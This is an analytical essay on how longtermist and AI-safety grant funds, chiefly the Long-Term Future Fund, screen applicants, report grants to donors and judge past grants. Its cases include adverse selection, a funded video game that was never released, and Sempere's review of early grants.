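Most failed grants only waste money, but some could do harm. An unconvincing, combative campaigner might turn officials against AI safety. A careless biologist might publish information that helps someone build a weapon. Work presented as safety research might mainly make AI systems more capable.

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Linchuan Zhang describes disguised cases in which fund managers looked into concerns about applicants. One application was full of fashionable terms and had endorsements from the community, but the managers could not see how the work differed from ordinary research to improve AI. In another, a different grantmaker told Zhang of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Zhang also investigated rumours about applicants and sometimes found credible evidence of plagiarism,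 faked data, broken contracts or harm to colleagues.

The managers sometimes looked outside the team for expertise they lacked. When an academic proposed research in an area nobody on the team knew, Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the supposedly new idea was a common line of inquiry. In another case he found an acquaintance whom his colleagues could vouch for. These cases are some evidence against the claim that the fund ignored outside experts, although it could still depend on personal networks to find them.

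Zhang gives one example of too much caution. He had some minor concerns about an applicant's history and began to investigate, but another funder paid for the project first, apparently without making the same checks. As far as he could later tell, none of his worries came true. If the other funder had waited, Zhang's caution might have delayed or prevented a good project.

The S-process makes harm harder to screen for, because one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded. But Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the rounds, can refuse to facilitate a grant when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company asked outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each organisation could respond positively or negatively, or abstain, and could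 add comments.

Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The panel's answers are not binding. The company at first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. Evaluators usually see how many organisations were for and against a grant, but only the company's staff and the funders see who said what.

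Organisations that work in a field may spot dangers that a generalist would miss, and they can be franker when their answers are confidential. But the company invited organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, such as FAR.AI, which Tallinn's evaluators had recommended for a large grant in 2025. Members may therefore be commenting on groups that compete with them for the same money, and a rejected applicant cannot find out whether a rival objected.

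### Adverse selection

Adverse selection is the tendency of a funder to receive projects that better-informed funders have already turned down. Suppose 100 projects need money and 40 of them are worth funding. An established fund backs 30 of the good ones and 10 of the others. A new donor then chooses from the remaining 60, of which 10 are good. If the donor assumes that 40% are still worth funding, they will be far too optimistic, because the true share is about 17%.

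The problem is bigger when the established fund chooses well. If 40 of 100 projects were good and the fund had backed 20 good ones and 20 others, a third of those left would be good, not much worse than the original 40%. A rejection should worry a new donor more when it comes from a funder who knew the project well.

Donors often don't know that a fund has already rejected a project. Several told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had paid for a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would support it and they could act faster. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project. Zhang explains that the fund seldom published its reasons for rejections because they might include private information, take a long time to write up or discourage other people from applying. Public rejections could also lead other funders to copy the fund's mistakes, he says, and donors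 often did not think to ask.

A commenter from Manifund questioned whether the problem deserved much effort, comparing early grants to start-up investments, where one enormous success can pay for 99 failures. Manifold, a prediction market site the commenter had helped to found, had looked unpromising to some funders, and the start-up programme Y Combinator had rejected it. Another reader objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do damage that exceeds the money spent.

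The Manifund commenter then described two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In one, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, so funding all of them produces a net benefit of 600. A screen that removed all four harmful projects would raise this to 1,000. But if it also had a 50% chance of rejecting the beneficial project, the expected benefit would be 500, which is less than from funding everything.

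In the other set, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding all five would do a net 1,000 units of harm, so a screen that removed the three harmful projects would be worthwhile even if it also rejected one of the good ones. The commenter thought the first set was closer to reality. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle this, and the answer is probably different for a blogging fellowship than for research on dangerous viruses.

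It makes sense to check most carefully when a project is risky, the request is large or the organisation has existed for years, since other funders have then had plenty of chances to support it. They may not have noticed a small request from a newcomer. Neel Nanda reasoned this way when he granted $60,000 through Manifund to a fellowship for people blogging about AI. He thought existing funders had missed it, so adverse selection was not a concern.

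Funders who share applications and evaluations, as they do at Lightcone Commons, are less likely to fund a project without knowing that others had good reasons to refuse. But Zhang warns that well-coordinated grantmakers may make the same mistakes as each other. A donor who reads a colleague's harsh assessment before forming an opinion may reject an excellent project they would otherwise have funded.

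### Legal limits

The charity that holds a fund's money can refuse to pay for a project even if it was judged good enough to fund. For example, the grants in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) still had to pass the Centre for Effective Altruism's check against its charitable objectives.

Grants to established charities are usually the simplest. In the United States, these charities generally fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which requires them to serve charitable purposes and limits their lobbying. A charity can also pay an individual or a company, but it must make sure the money supports charitable work and doesn't merely enrich the recipient. This involves defining the work, writing an agreement and sometimes checking how the recipient spent the money. For a $10,000 stipend, these tasks can be a large part of the cost of making the grant.

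Policy work needs particular care because a charity may pay for research on how to regulate AI but may do only limited lobbying for a particular bill and may not support a candidate for office. Organisations under section 501(c)(4) can lobby much more freely, so a charity that funds one has to make sure its money is spent within the charity's own limits.

These difficulties were among Caleb Parikh's reasons for leaving the Long-Term Future Fund. He said that grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy or non-partisan advocacy were legally complex. Most of the fund's grants were well within what CEA could do, but many of the unusual ones took a disproportionate amount of time, and some could have damaged CEA's reputation. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

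All three kinds of grant remain within the scope of the Transformative AI Fund, and EA Funds and CEA are trying to make them easier to process. Lightcone Commons also accepts individuals, companies, 501(c)(4) organisations and groups outside the United States. Sending the old fund's money to Lightcone Commons may reduce CEA's paperwork, but donors gave that money to a charity, so it must still be spent on charitable purposes.

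## Reporting grants to donors and the public

Donors to a pooled fund can judge its managers only by what the managers publish afterwards. They usually publish a payout report, which lists the grants from a period, sometimes with reasons. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave reasons for every grant, sometimes at great length. By 2023 they explained about one in twenty and left some grants out.

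### Long explanations in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) covers 21 grants worth $875,150. The manager who most liked an application usually wrote the explanation, so the entries vary a great deal. Helen Toner explained a grant for a careers workshop in one short paragraph. Oliver Habryka often quoted the application, set out his reasons and then listed his concerns. He thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback to both the groups they supported and those they turned down. He tried to give his real reasons, even when another argument would have been easier to defend in public, because he wanted readers to understand his future decisions.

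Habryka's entry on AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on research projects, tells readers a lot about a $25,000 grant. It begins with the organisers' account of their plan, why the field needed it and how they would measure results. Habryka had heard good things from past participants but was not sure he had seen significant benefits from earlier camps. He wanted more opportunities for people in Europe, but worried that a mediocre camp might become the main centre for AI alignment there. Reviews of past camps suggested that personal conflicts had affected many participants, and a grantmaker at CEA added that a bad experience could put very talented people off the field. Habryka still considered the grant a good bet, but wanted to talk to the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

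The long format also made thin reasoning visible. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers. For each, he wrote that the research looked promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the person. He mentioned that he had founded a company with one of them. The managers also listed two grants they had recommended but CEA had not approved. One would have bought copies of a Harry Potter fan novel for winners of mathematics competitions. Private donors funded both.

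Publishing the grants let outsiders criticise them. In a review of AI alignment work, the writer Larks complained that the managers had given over a quarter of the fund's money to major organisations. Larks thought donors could easily assess those themselves, and that many gave to the fund to reach smaller projects they could not find alone. Habryka found this reasonably convincing and gave it as one of his reasons for focusing on small projects.

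### Shorter reports and optional disclosure

Later that year the fund gave AI Safety Camp another $29,000, and this time Habryka explained the decision in three sentences. His reasoning was mostly the same as before, more past participants had given him positive accounts, and he had come to think that such programmes mattered more than he had realised. He did not say what had changed his mind or whether he had held the talks with the organisers. Habryka said the report was shorter because internal restructuring, discussions about the fund's scope and fundraising had left the managers less time to write.

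The explanations did not shrink steadily, however. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) runs to well over 10,000 words for 27 grants. Adam Gleave explained in it how he valued extra money for doctoral students. He estimated that $20,000 a year could buy 2 to 8 more productive hours a week, or roughly $50 to $200 an hour. For an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, he would gladly pay $50, lean slightly towards paying $100, and lean against paying $200. A student could use those figures to judge whether a request was reasonable. The managers also disclosed their scores for one grant, $35,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research. Four of the six had given it the highest possible score.

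In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced that grantees could now opt out of the Long-Term Future Fund's public reports. Previously, someone who could not accept a public report could ask for an anonymous entry, or the fund could refer the request to a private donor. The next report, *December 2021*, covers grants from August to December and omits two at the recipients' request. It includes $44,552 for unnamed people working on AI safety infrastructure, a grant made largely because the EA Infrastructure Fund had recommended it. It gives no reasons for several other grants. Bergal and colleagues explained that they had more grants to describe and little time. In future, they expected to write one sentence about most grants and more about the large or especially interesting ones.

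### One line per grant

The fund's next report appeared in mid-2023 and covered 16 months. Bergal and colleagues explained 15 grants and listed the rest in a table with the recipient, amount, month and a phrase describing the work.

In the previous report, Evan Hubinger explained the original grant to PIBBSS, the interdisciplinary fellowship, and his worry that fellows might leave the field. This report lists another $180,200, which the fund added in June 2022. The only explanation in the table is that the money was for a local residency and more fellows than the organisers had expected. A donor who remembered Hubinger's worry could not learn from this why the managers had agreed to expand the programme, apparently before the first fellows had finished.

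The managers did not keep to their plan to explain the larger grants. They gave a short explanation for a $10,000 research retreat, but only one line each for $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI and $250,000 for a large conference whose organisers remained anonymous.

A one-line table entry can also be too short to answer the questions it raises. Linchuan Zhang described a $71,000 grant to Solomon Sia as exploratory work on how the United States could better regulate prediction markets. The table lists a $138,000 grant to Sia to "lobby" the regulator and legalise those markets. Since charities may do only limited lobbying, a donor might reasonably want to know how the two grants were related and what the second one paid for.

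The managers published another payout report that covered grants up to March 2024. After that, donors relied mainly on EA Funds' grants database, which uses the same one-line format.

### Why Bergal ended compulsory reporting

While Asya Bergal was chair, she stopped requiring managers to write detailed reports because they could not keep up with applications. She also stopped requiring grantees to be named publicly because she believed this gave the fund access to better projects.

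In her account of stepping down, she described both changes as a choice between making more good grants and contributing to the "epistemic commons", the public reasoning that others can learn from. She had always thought this fund could do more good through its grants, and she stood by both decisions, though she accepted that others could disagree. She had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing explanations on their own initiative, but in hindsight she thought it obvious that they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them.

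A rough calculation can test her argument about time. The 2023 report covers 327 paid grants, perhaps 275 of them public. If each explanation took an hour, explaining the public grants would have taken 275 hours, or about nine weeks of the whole team's time over 16 months, at 30 hours a week. That is a lot while applicants are waiting for answers. But explaining 30 grants would have taken only one week. If the managers had picked those 30 at random, donors would also have seen ordinary decisions, not just the ones somebody wanted to write about.

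It is harder to test whether privacy brought in better projects. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants, which totaled $1.41 million, or 11% of the funding the managers recommended. These grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all grants paid in that period, which suggests that most were modest payments to individuals or small projects. No published figure shows how many of the 52 would have refused the money if the fund had required public reporting. If nearly all would have accepted it, the fund gained little by letting them opt out.

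Changes in the fund's income may also help explain why reporting declined and then revived. At the end of 2021, Bergal and colleagues reported two large grants to the fund, $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bergal expected the fund to depend mainly on large funders from then on. Such funders can question managers directly, so they need a public report less. In 2022, Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money, and the fund published no detailed account of that year's grants.

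When the 2023 report came out, Open Philanthropy was withdrawing its regular support and the fund's managers wanted to raise at least $10 million. Bergal expected the fund to publish more often as it did more of its own fundraising. The heavier workload would have reduced reporting anyway, so the timing does not prove that the fund gave small donors less information because it needed them less.

### What donors and applicants lost

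Several people told Bergal that they were disappointed by the lack of detailed reports. Donors who see only names and amounts cannot tell why the managers chose those recipients. They have to recognise the names or trust the managers, and the people most likely to recognise the names are already in the field. A reader of Bergal's 2023 report thanked the managers for explaining technical projects in ordinary language and thought the effort was probably worthwhile.

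Applicants lost a guide to the fund's standards. One entry from April 2022 records $25,000 for "alignment theory agenda evaluation". Someone planning a similar project cannot tell whether the managers liked the idea, the person or a reference from a well-known researcher. The fictional applications the managers published in 2023 only partly filled this gap, because they gave little detail about applicants' ability and fit.

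### The fund's description of itself

Critics also argued that the Long-Term Future Fund described itself too broadly. It said its purpose was to improve the long-term future, with AI and pandemics as the main dangers. One critic suggested that, to be more accurate, the fund should tell donors that many grants so far had gone to work on AI risk, that the managers expected this to continue at least in the short term, and that other applications were still welcome. The person who replied for the fund agreed with many of the critic's points and promised improvements.

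The fund's own lists increasingly support the criticism. By a hand count, projects clearly about AI received 44% of the money in April 2019, 62% in May 2021 and 67% in late 2021. The 2019 share excludes $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which some might count as indirect support for AI safety. When the fund closed, Caleb Parikh acknowledged in a footnote to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund had become mostly focused on AI risk over the previous few years.

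The fund's managers did pay for work on other subjects, so the old description was a fair guide for applicants, who needed to know what the fund might support. It was less useful to donors, because someone who gave $1,000 mainly to prevent pandemics would probably have wanted to know that biosecurity received about a quarter of the money or less. The fund could have solved this by showing each subject's share of the previous year's grants beside the donation button.

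The fund's preference for small projects was also unclear to some donors. A commenter on Habryka's late 2019 report had thought the fund supported the most cost-effective long-term projects of any size. The commenter accepted that a focus on very small projects might be reasonable, but did not think outsiders would realise the fund had one. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund already concentrated on larger organisations, which left more good opportunities among small and early projects.

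EA Funds describes the Transformative AI Fund's scope much more plainly, warning donors that the fund focuses almost exclusively on AI and advising anyone who doubts AI's importance to give elsewhere. It is less careful in describing the staff. It promises donors "a full-time team that sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes", but the fund opened with one full-time grantmaker and no grants of its own to track.

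### What each fund publishes now

| Fund | What it publishes, and when | Reasons given | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Database of public grants; quarterly reports, with the first due by the end of 2026 | Promised for a representative selection | Details of private grants, which will count only towards totals |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Table of recipients, amounts and purposes after each round | None for individual recommendations | Some evaluators' names |
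| Manifund | Donor, recipient and amount for each grant, on its website | Usually a public comment by the regrantor | Little, since it sends confidential projects elsewhere |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Annual report, with a public summary | General description of the work | Amounts, in the 2025 summary |
| Frontier AI Fund | Number of grantees and broad types of work | None in public | Its full report, except from people considering gifts of over $100,000 |

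The first report from the Transformative AI Fund had not appeared by early October 2026 and was not yet overdue. EA Funds plans to break down the grants by cause and size and assess their impact. Grantees of the old fund could opt out of public reports by asking, but the new fund intends to leave a grant out of its database only if its managers and the grantee agree that the work should not be public.

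The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes detailed figures without explaining them. In 2025, for example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received a speculation grant of $235,000, but the evaluators later recommended only $85,000. The published table does not show whether they disliked the project, thought it needed less money or expected somebody else to pay. The fund says the table contains most of the round's recommendations, but the listed amounts add up to the full $34.33 million, so little or nothing seems to be missing.

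The table shows how much each group of evaluators recommended, so readers can also use it to make a limited check for conflicts of interest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was an evaluator on the Main Track. His organisation was recommended for $1,607,000, but $1,561,000 of that came from the Freedom Track evaluators, a group he did not belong to. Readers cannot make the same check for the three anonymous evaluators, two on the Main Track and one on the Freedom Track, so they have to trust the organisers to enforce the rules on conflicts.

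Manifund's regrantors give more reasons than the other grantmakers in the table. Manifund's summary of the cycle that began in April 2025 has 25 entries for money from regrantors to the eight best-funded projects. It includes a reason for 19 of them, which account for about 94% of the money. Some reasons are very brief. Richard Ngo explained giving $100,000 to Apart Research in one sentence that praised its culture of hands-on experiments and how well it had carried out its work.

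Marius Hobbhahn was more candid about his $25,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure. He wrote that it took about half of his remaining budget, which he had meant to use to support individuals studying scheming by AI systems. Most of the other comments read like endorsements. Regrantors post them where the recipient and other donors will see them, so they have a reason to praise the project and say little about their doubts.

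### When privacy is worth its cost

Privacy is easiest to justify for individuals, who may not want future employers to know about their finances. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave an anonymous doctoral student $41,869 for home office equipment, a cleaning service, meal replacements and similar costs. Gleave published his reasons for the grant at length without naming the student. Donors could judge his argument that the money would give the student more time for research, and applicants could learn from it. Donors could not check whether the student was a friend of a fund manager, but the fund could disclose such a connection without naming the student.

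Naming the funder can affect a policy project. In 2023 Zhang thought that a link with effective altruism had gone from a slight advantage to a moderate handicap for Sia's work on prediction markets. Sia and a collaborator disagreed and still considered it an advantage. If Zhang was right, a useful project could have lost access to officials by disclosing its funder. But officials and voters have a legitimate interest in knowing who pays the people advising on regulation, particularly when the funder's reputation might change how they receive the advice. Delaying disclosure by a year or two might protect a sensitive negotiation without hiding the funder permanently.

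Managers also write less freely when the subject of a report will read it. The Long-Term Future Fund showed its reports to grantees before publication, which helped catch mistakes but probably softened some criticism without removing all of it. Parikh published his doubts about Conjecture's leadership alongside his recommendation to fund its workshop in Japan. Conjecture then sent him its own review of the event and told him that some Japanese participants were thinking of starting an alignment organisation, and he added both to the entry. Keeping the report private would have spared the company some embarrassment, but donors would not have seen the criticism or the response.

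Limiting who can read the Frontier AI Fund's reports makes sense when a leak could damage a grantee. But Longview Philanthropy selects readers by how much they might give, and a person considering a $100,000 donation is not necessarily more discreet than one considering $1,000. Longview could share sensitive details only with selected donors and still publish how much money went to each type of work, as EA Funds has promised to do for its private grants.

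## Judging whether past grants were good

A grant to reduce catastrophic risk works if it makes a disaster less likely, but nobody can observe that directly. If AI causes no catastrophe in the next 30 years, it will still be hard to say whether a $30,000 research stipend in 2019 helped prevent one. Reviewers therefore look at more immediate signs, such as whether the researcher published anything, found a job in the field or raised money from a larger funder. These signs can mislead, because a published paper may be useless and a researcher who publishes nothing may have given a colleague an important idea. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, notes that experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a particular grant is beneficial or harmful.

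A grant may also have contributed little to a project that clearly succeeded. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant, and reviewers can observe only what happened. If another funder would have paid for the same project a month later, the grant only let the project start a month sooner.

### How 17 failures in 20 can be a good result

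Hits-based giving accepts many failures because a few large successes can outweigh them. For example, a fund might make 20 grants of $50,000 each. If somebody could put a dollar value on the results, they might find that 17 grants achieved nothing, two produced $400,000 of benefit each, and one produced $5 million. The fund would have spent $1 million and achieved $5.8 million of good. A cautious fund that spent the same amount on 20 safe projects, each producing $75,000 of benefit, would have no failures but would achieve only $1.5 million of good.

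Nearly all of the risky fund's result comes from one project, so our judgment of the fund depends on how much credit it deserves for that project. The table gives the fund full credit for the two smaller successes and varies the chance that the largest would have happened without the fund.

| Chance the big success would have happened anyway | Credit for the big success | Portfolio total |
|---|---|---|
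| 0% | $5.0M | $5.8M |
| 50% | $2.5M | $3.3M |
| 80% | $1.0M | $1.8M |
| 90% | $0.5M | $1.3M |

In the last row, the fund does worse than its cautious rival.

A fund with 20 failures could say that its big success has yet to arrive, and over a short period nobody could prove it wrong. Suppose a skilled fund has a 5% chance of a big success with each grant and a careless fund has a 1% chance. After 20 grants, the skilled fund still has a 36% chance of having had none, and the careless one has an 18% chance of having had at least one. But the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants. Over that many, the skilled fund would average about 41 big successes and the careless one about eight. That gap would be easy to see if somebody had defined a big success in advance and listed each one.

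### The April 2019 grants

When the fund's managers posted their recommendations in April 2019, readers objected to several of them. The $28,000 grant to print *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction novel about scientific thinking, was easy to criticise. The organisers of two mathematics olympiads were to give copies to about 650 competitors, at roughly $43 each, although anyone could read it free online.

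Oliver Habryka had published his reasons with the recommendation. He wrote that the book had brought a substantial number of the community's top people into it, including some of that round's grantees and some of those choosing the grants. He thought the competitors were unusually able and young enough to change their plans. His case was weakest on the organisers, since he did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him. But the applicant was working with teams that had done similar projects successfully, and Habryka saw little that could go badly wrong.

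His evidence about the novel overrepresents people who joined the community because of it, since readers who were indifferent to it, or who decided its fans were strange, are not in the community to be asked. Grantmakers who loved the book may also have overestimated its effect on others.

Since CEA turned the grant down and private donors paid for the books, the dispute is some evidence about the managers' judgement but not about what the fund's money achieved. To find out whether the critics were right, somebody would have to ask the competitors years later whether they read the book and whether it affected their careers, and ask the same questions of competitors from a year without free copies.

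One more favorable reader called the report the most detailed of its kind and pointed out that it would let people assess the fund's record later. Some of the explanations do allow this. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alexander Turner but said he thought Turner's research direction was very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the central problems of AI alignment. He would probably not have supported the grant without endorsements from other researchers. By the time he recommended a later grant of $220,000 to Turner, he had partly changed his mind, and readers can learn from that change only because he had written down his doubts.

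### A review of 23 early grants

Two years later, an outside researcher, Sempere (2021), checked what had become of the grantees. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covers 23 grants worth $803,650 from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. It leaves out another five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For each of the 23, Sempere searched Google and two community forums, read what he found and put the grant into one of five categories. He mostly did not contact the grantees, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without their help.

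| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than his table suggests. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Among the 17 grants he could judge, the share is 65%. If the other six had all turned out well, the overall rate would be 74%. The missing information therefore matters more than any single rating, especially since those six grants were larger than average.

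Sempere published two of his assessments in full. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Even if the fund had paid him $39,000 in each of those two years, each view would have cost less than ten cents. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its value depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, which he could not measure. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from his supporters, so the fund could not take all the credit.

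The other example is a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, holding 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, though he relied largely on the organiser's account. He thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier.

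At first he took a lack of online information about a grant as a sign that it had failed. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work did much better than the rest. A fund could raise its success rate by requiring such experience, but it would mostly support people who could afford to start without pay.

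Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, then suggested that it might reflect the right amount of risk. One reader wondered instead whether so many successes meant that the fund was taking too little risk. The table cannot settle this, because it shows how many grants succeeded but not how large each success was. Sempere judged each grant by its own stated purpose, so a workshop that took place as planned could get the same rating as research that changed the field. As another reader pointed out, a single grant might account for 99% of the total benefit, and it could even be one that fell short of expectations.

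The review also covers an early period, when the fund made far fewer grants. Sempere kept his assessments of the other 21 grants private, because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Donors therefore can't check his ratings of those grants. He did share the assessments with some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful.

### The fund's own list of successes

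The successes that the Long-Term Future Fund itself has named include MATS, Manifold Markets and AXRP, a podcast of interviews with researchers about reducing risks from AI. All three lasted, and anyone can check that they exist. Manifold is a particularly useful example for defenders of hits-based giving, because some other funders had thought it unpromising.

A list of successes chosen by the fund is still weak evidence about its whole record. Even 20 successes would be only about 2% of its grants. That could be an excellent or a poor result, depending on how much the 20 projects achieved and how much of that would have happened anyway. To judge this, donors would need to know the size of each grant, who else funded the project and what its founders would have done without the grant.

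Asya Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that most of the fund's impact was well documented in its payout reports and grants database. Those sources record who received money and what for, but seldom what happened after the grant.

### The $100,000 video game

In 2024 a member of the effective altruism forum looked through the grants database to see what had become of some past projects. In July 2022 the fund had granted Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the forum member could find no trace of the game. The company had released only one game, a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

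The critic also argued that the game would have been a poor use of money even if it had been released, because Robert Miles had explained the problem clearly in two videos in 2017. The critic wrote that a charity could have used $100,000 to save 20 to 30 children's lives or pay for about 4,000 cataract operations. The critic mentioned numerous other cases, "many even worse", but did not name them, and believed that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's and did not realise how the fund used their money.

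The lead evaluator for the grant replied that it looked bad in retrospect and that he would probably not make it again. He explained that the fund had approved it when money was most abundant, partly because of FTX, and good projects were very hard to find. He still thought games were a promising way to explain AI safety. At market rates, $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of a good engineer's time, and start-ups often waste that much on a product that never works. He begged donors not to expect GiveWell's standard of evidence from anyone trying to improve the long-term future.

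A second fund manager pointed out that the fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, so the fund could never put as much work into each decision. He was more sceptical about games. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, yet he knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, though he did know people who had because of Miles's videos. The lead evaluator answered that several people had told him they discovered AI safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Since two managers of the same fund disagreed this much about a famous finished game, a donor is unlikely to be able to value an unfinished one reliably.

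A third manager said that grantees sent in progress reports every six months, and he believed that the developer had worked the promised hours. The fund had paid the whole grant without tying it to milestones, which he thought might have been a mistake. For a similar grant now, the fund would try to agree on concrete targets first, although that could double the time needed to assess an application. He was reluctant to demand money back for poor progress unless both sides had agreed at the start on what good progress meant.

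Another objection to the comparison with children's lives was that the fund had promised its donors to spend their money on the long-term future, so it could not have paid for cataract operations. That answers the charge against the managers, but the comparison is still fair for a donor deciding which fund to support.

The excuse about abundant money is only partly convincing. The fund's bar was lower in 2022, but this project may still not have met it, and one defender of the fund's general approach guessed that it had not. The managers also chose to spend donations as they arrived. A year later, when they were putting good applications on hold, $100,000 would have paid for several of them.

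Another reader distinguished between projects that have no effect and projects that are never finished. Nobody can reliably predict whether a game will become popular or change a player's career, so a funder has to accept that most games will have no effect. But it should be much easier to predict whether the game will be made at all. If many grantees never made what they were paid to make, the fund had a problem with vetting or supervision, and hits-based giving does not excuse that. A harsher critic complained that the fund had created an environment in which nothing could count as a mistake, because everyone expected most projects to fail.

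One grant had produced no public result after nearly two years, but readers can't tell from this case how often that happened, because the critic did not say how many grants the search had covered or how many had gone well. A search engine also misses some real work, as Sempere had learned. One of the managers asked for the list of other cases so that he could compare it with the fund's private progress reports. He added that the fund had already commissioned some retrospective evaluation but had been unhappy with the results. Donors would have learned far more from a published comparison than from the argument about the game.

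### What outside evaluators checked

In 2023 Giving What We Can evaluated and recommended both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, but it needed to answer applicants faster and record better reasons for its grants. These findings are mainly about how the fund worked. A sound process makes good grants more likely, but judging past grants also requires checking how they turned out.

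For Townsend's report on the Longview fund, Longview showed the evaluators its internal procedures and a selection of its reasoning, with some important details removed. They examined one grant in depth and found no serious gaps in the argument, but they lacked the technical expertise to check most of its premises. They also looked at an older grant whose results they could verify, and the recipient had done at least as well as Longview had forecast. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one grant, and Longview helped choose what the evaluators saw.

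The evaluators were not fully independent either. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports. It gave up its role in the fund's communications partway through the evaluation and disclosed the conflict prominently. Townsend also criticised his own organisation's public reports for leaving out the arguments against each grant that Longview had considered privately.

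Each evaluation took about ten days of a researcher's time on average, including planning and correspondence. The evaluators could not tell which fund would do more good with an extra dollar, so they recommended both and split their own catastrophic risk fund equally between them. They had first planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective projects. After outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet that standard, they asked instead whether donors had a clearly better option. A fund can pass this test because it is excellent or because it has few competitors.

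One reader complained that the way Giving What We Can presented its recommendations had led them to assume the Long-Term Future Fund was comparable to GiveWell. The evaluator replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview, so someone very worried about AI might reasonably prefer the fund even if its evidence was weaker. He also feared that warning labels could make donors too pessimistic. But a short label saying that the recommendation rested on weaker evidence, which is roughly what the reader wanted, would still have left the choice to donors.

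*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both catastrophic risk funds among Giving What We Can's next priorities for re-evaluation. The organisation was still relying on the 2023 results when both funds announced in 2026 that they were closing.

Giving What We Can had not evaluated the Transformative AI Fund when it launched, and decided that its verdict on the old fund did not apply to a new team with a different scope. In its listing for the new fund, it counts the old managers' seed grant as a positive signal, since they could have spent that money themselves, but they kept about three times as much, which weakens the signal. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation once the new managers have made enough grants to review, probably in early 2027. By then the evaluators will be able to examine how the new team makes decisions, but few of its grants will have had time to succeed or fail.

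### Records that would let outsiders judge

A fund could make its record much easier to judge by writing down a few forecasts when it approves a grant. For a research stipend, a manager might put a 70% chance on the researcher publishing a paper within a year, and a 5% chance on her leading a research team within five. One failed forecast would prove little, but if the manager made 100 forecasts at 70% and only 40 came true, donors would know that the manager was too optimistic. The forecasts would also separate long shots from grants that managers expected to deliver something modest, so nobody could later call a disappointing grant a long shot.

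Longview already makes such forecasts for some grants. Townsend reports that they were optional, and that by 2023 Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Checking only renewed grants will tend to make the forecasters look more accurate than they are, because a funder is less likely to renew a grant that has gone badly.

The fund would also need to find out what happened to every grant, including the embarrassing ones. Spending half an hour on each of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants would take one person only about 410 hours, or roughly ten weeks, and the six-monthly progress reports would supply much of the information. One commenter on the video game suggested sending grantees a short form that reminded them of their original plans, with random checks to discourage exaggeration. The evaluator could then study the claimed successes and a random sample of the other grants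 in more depth.

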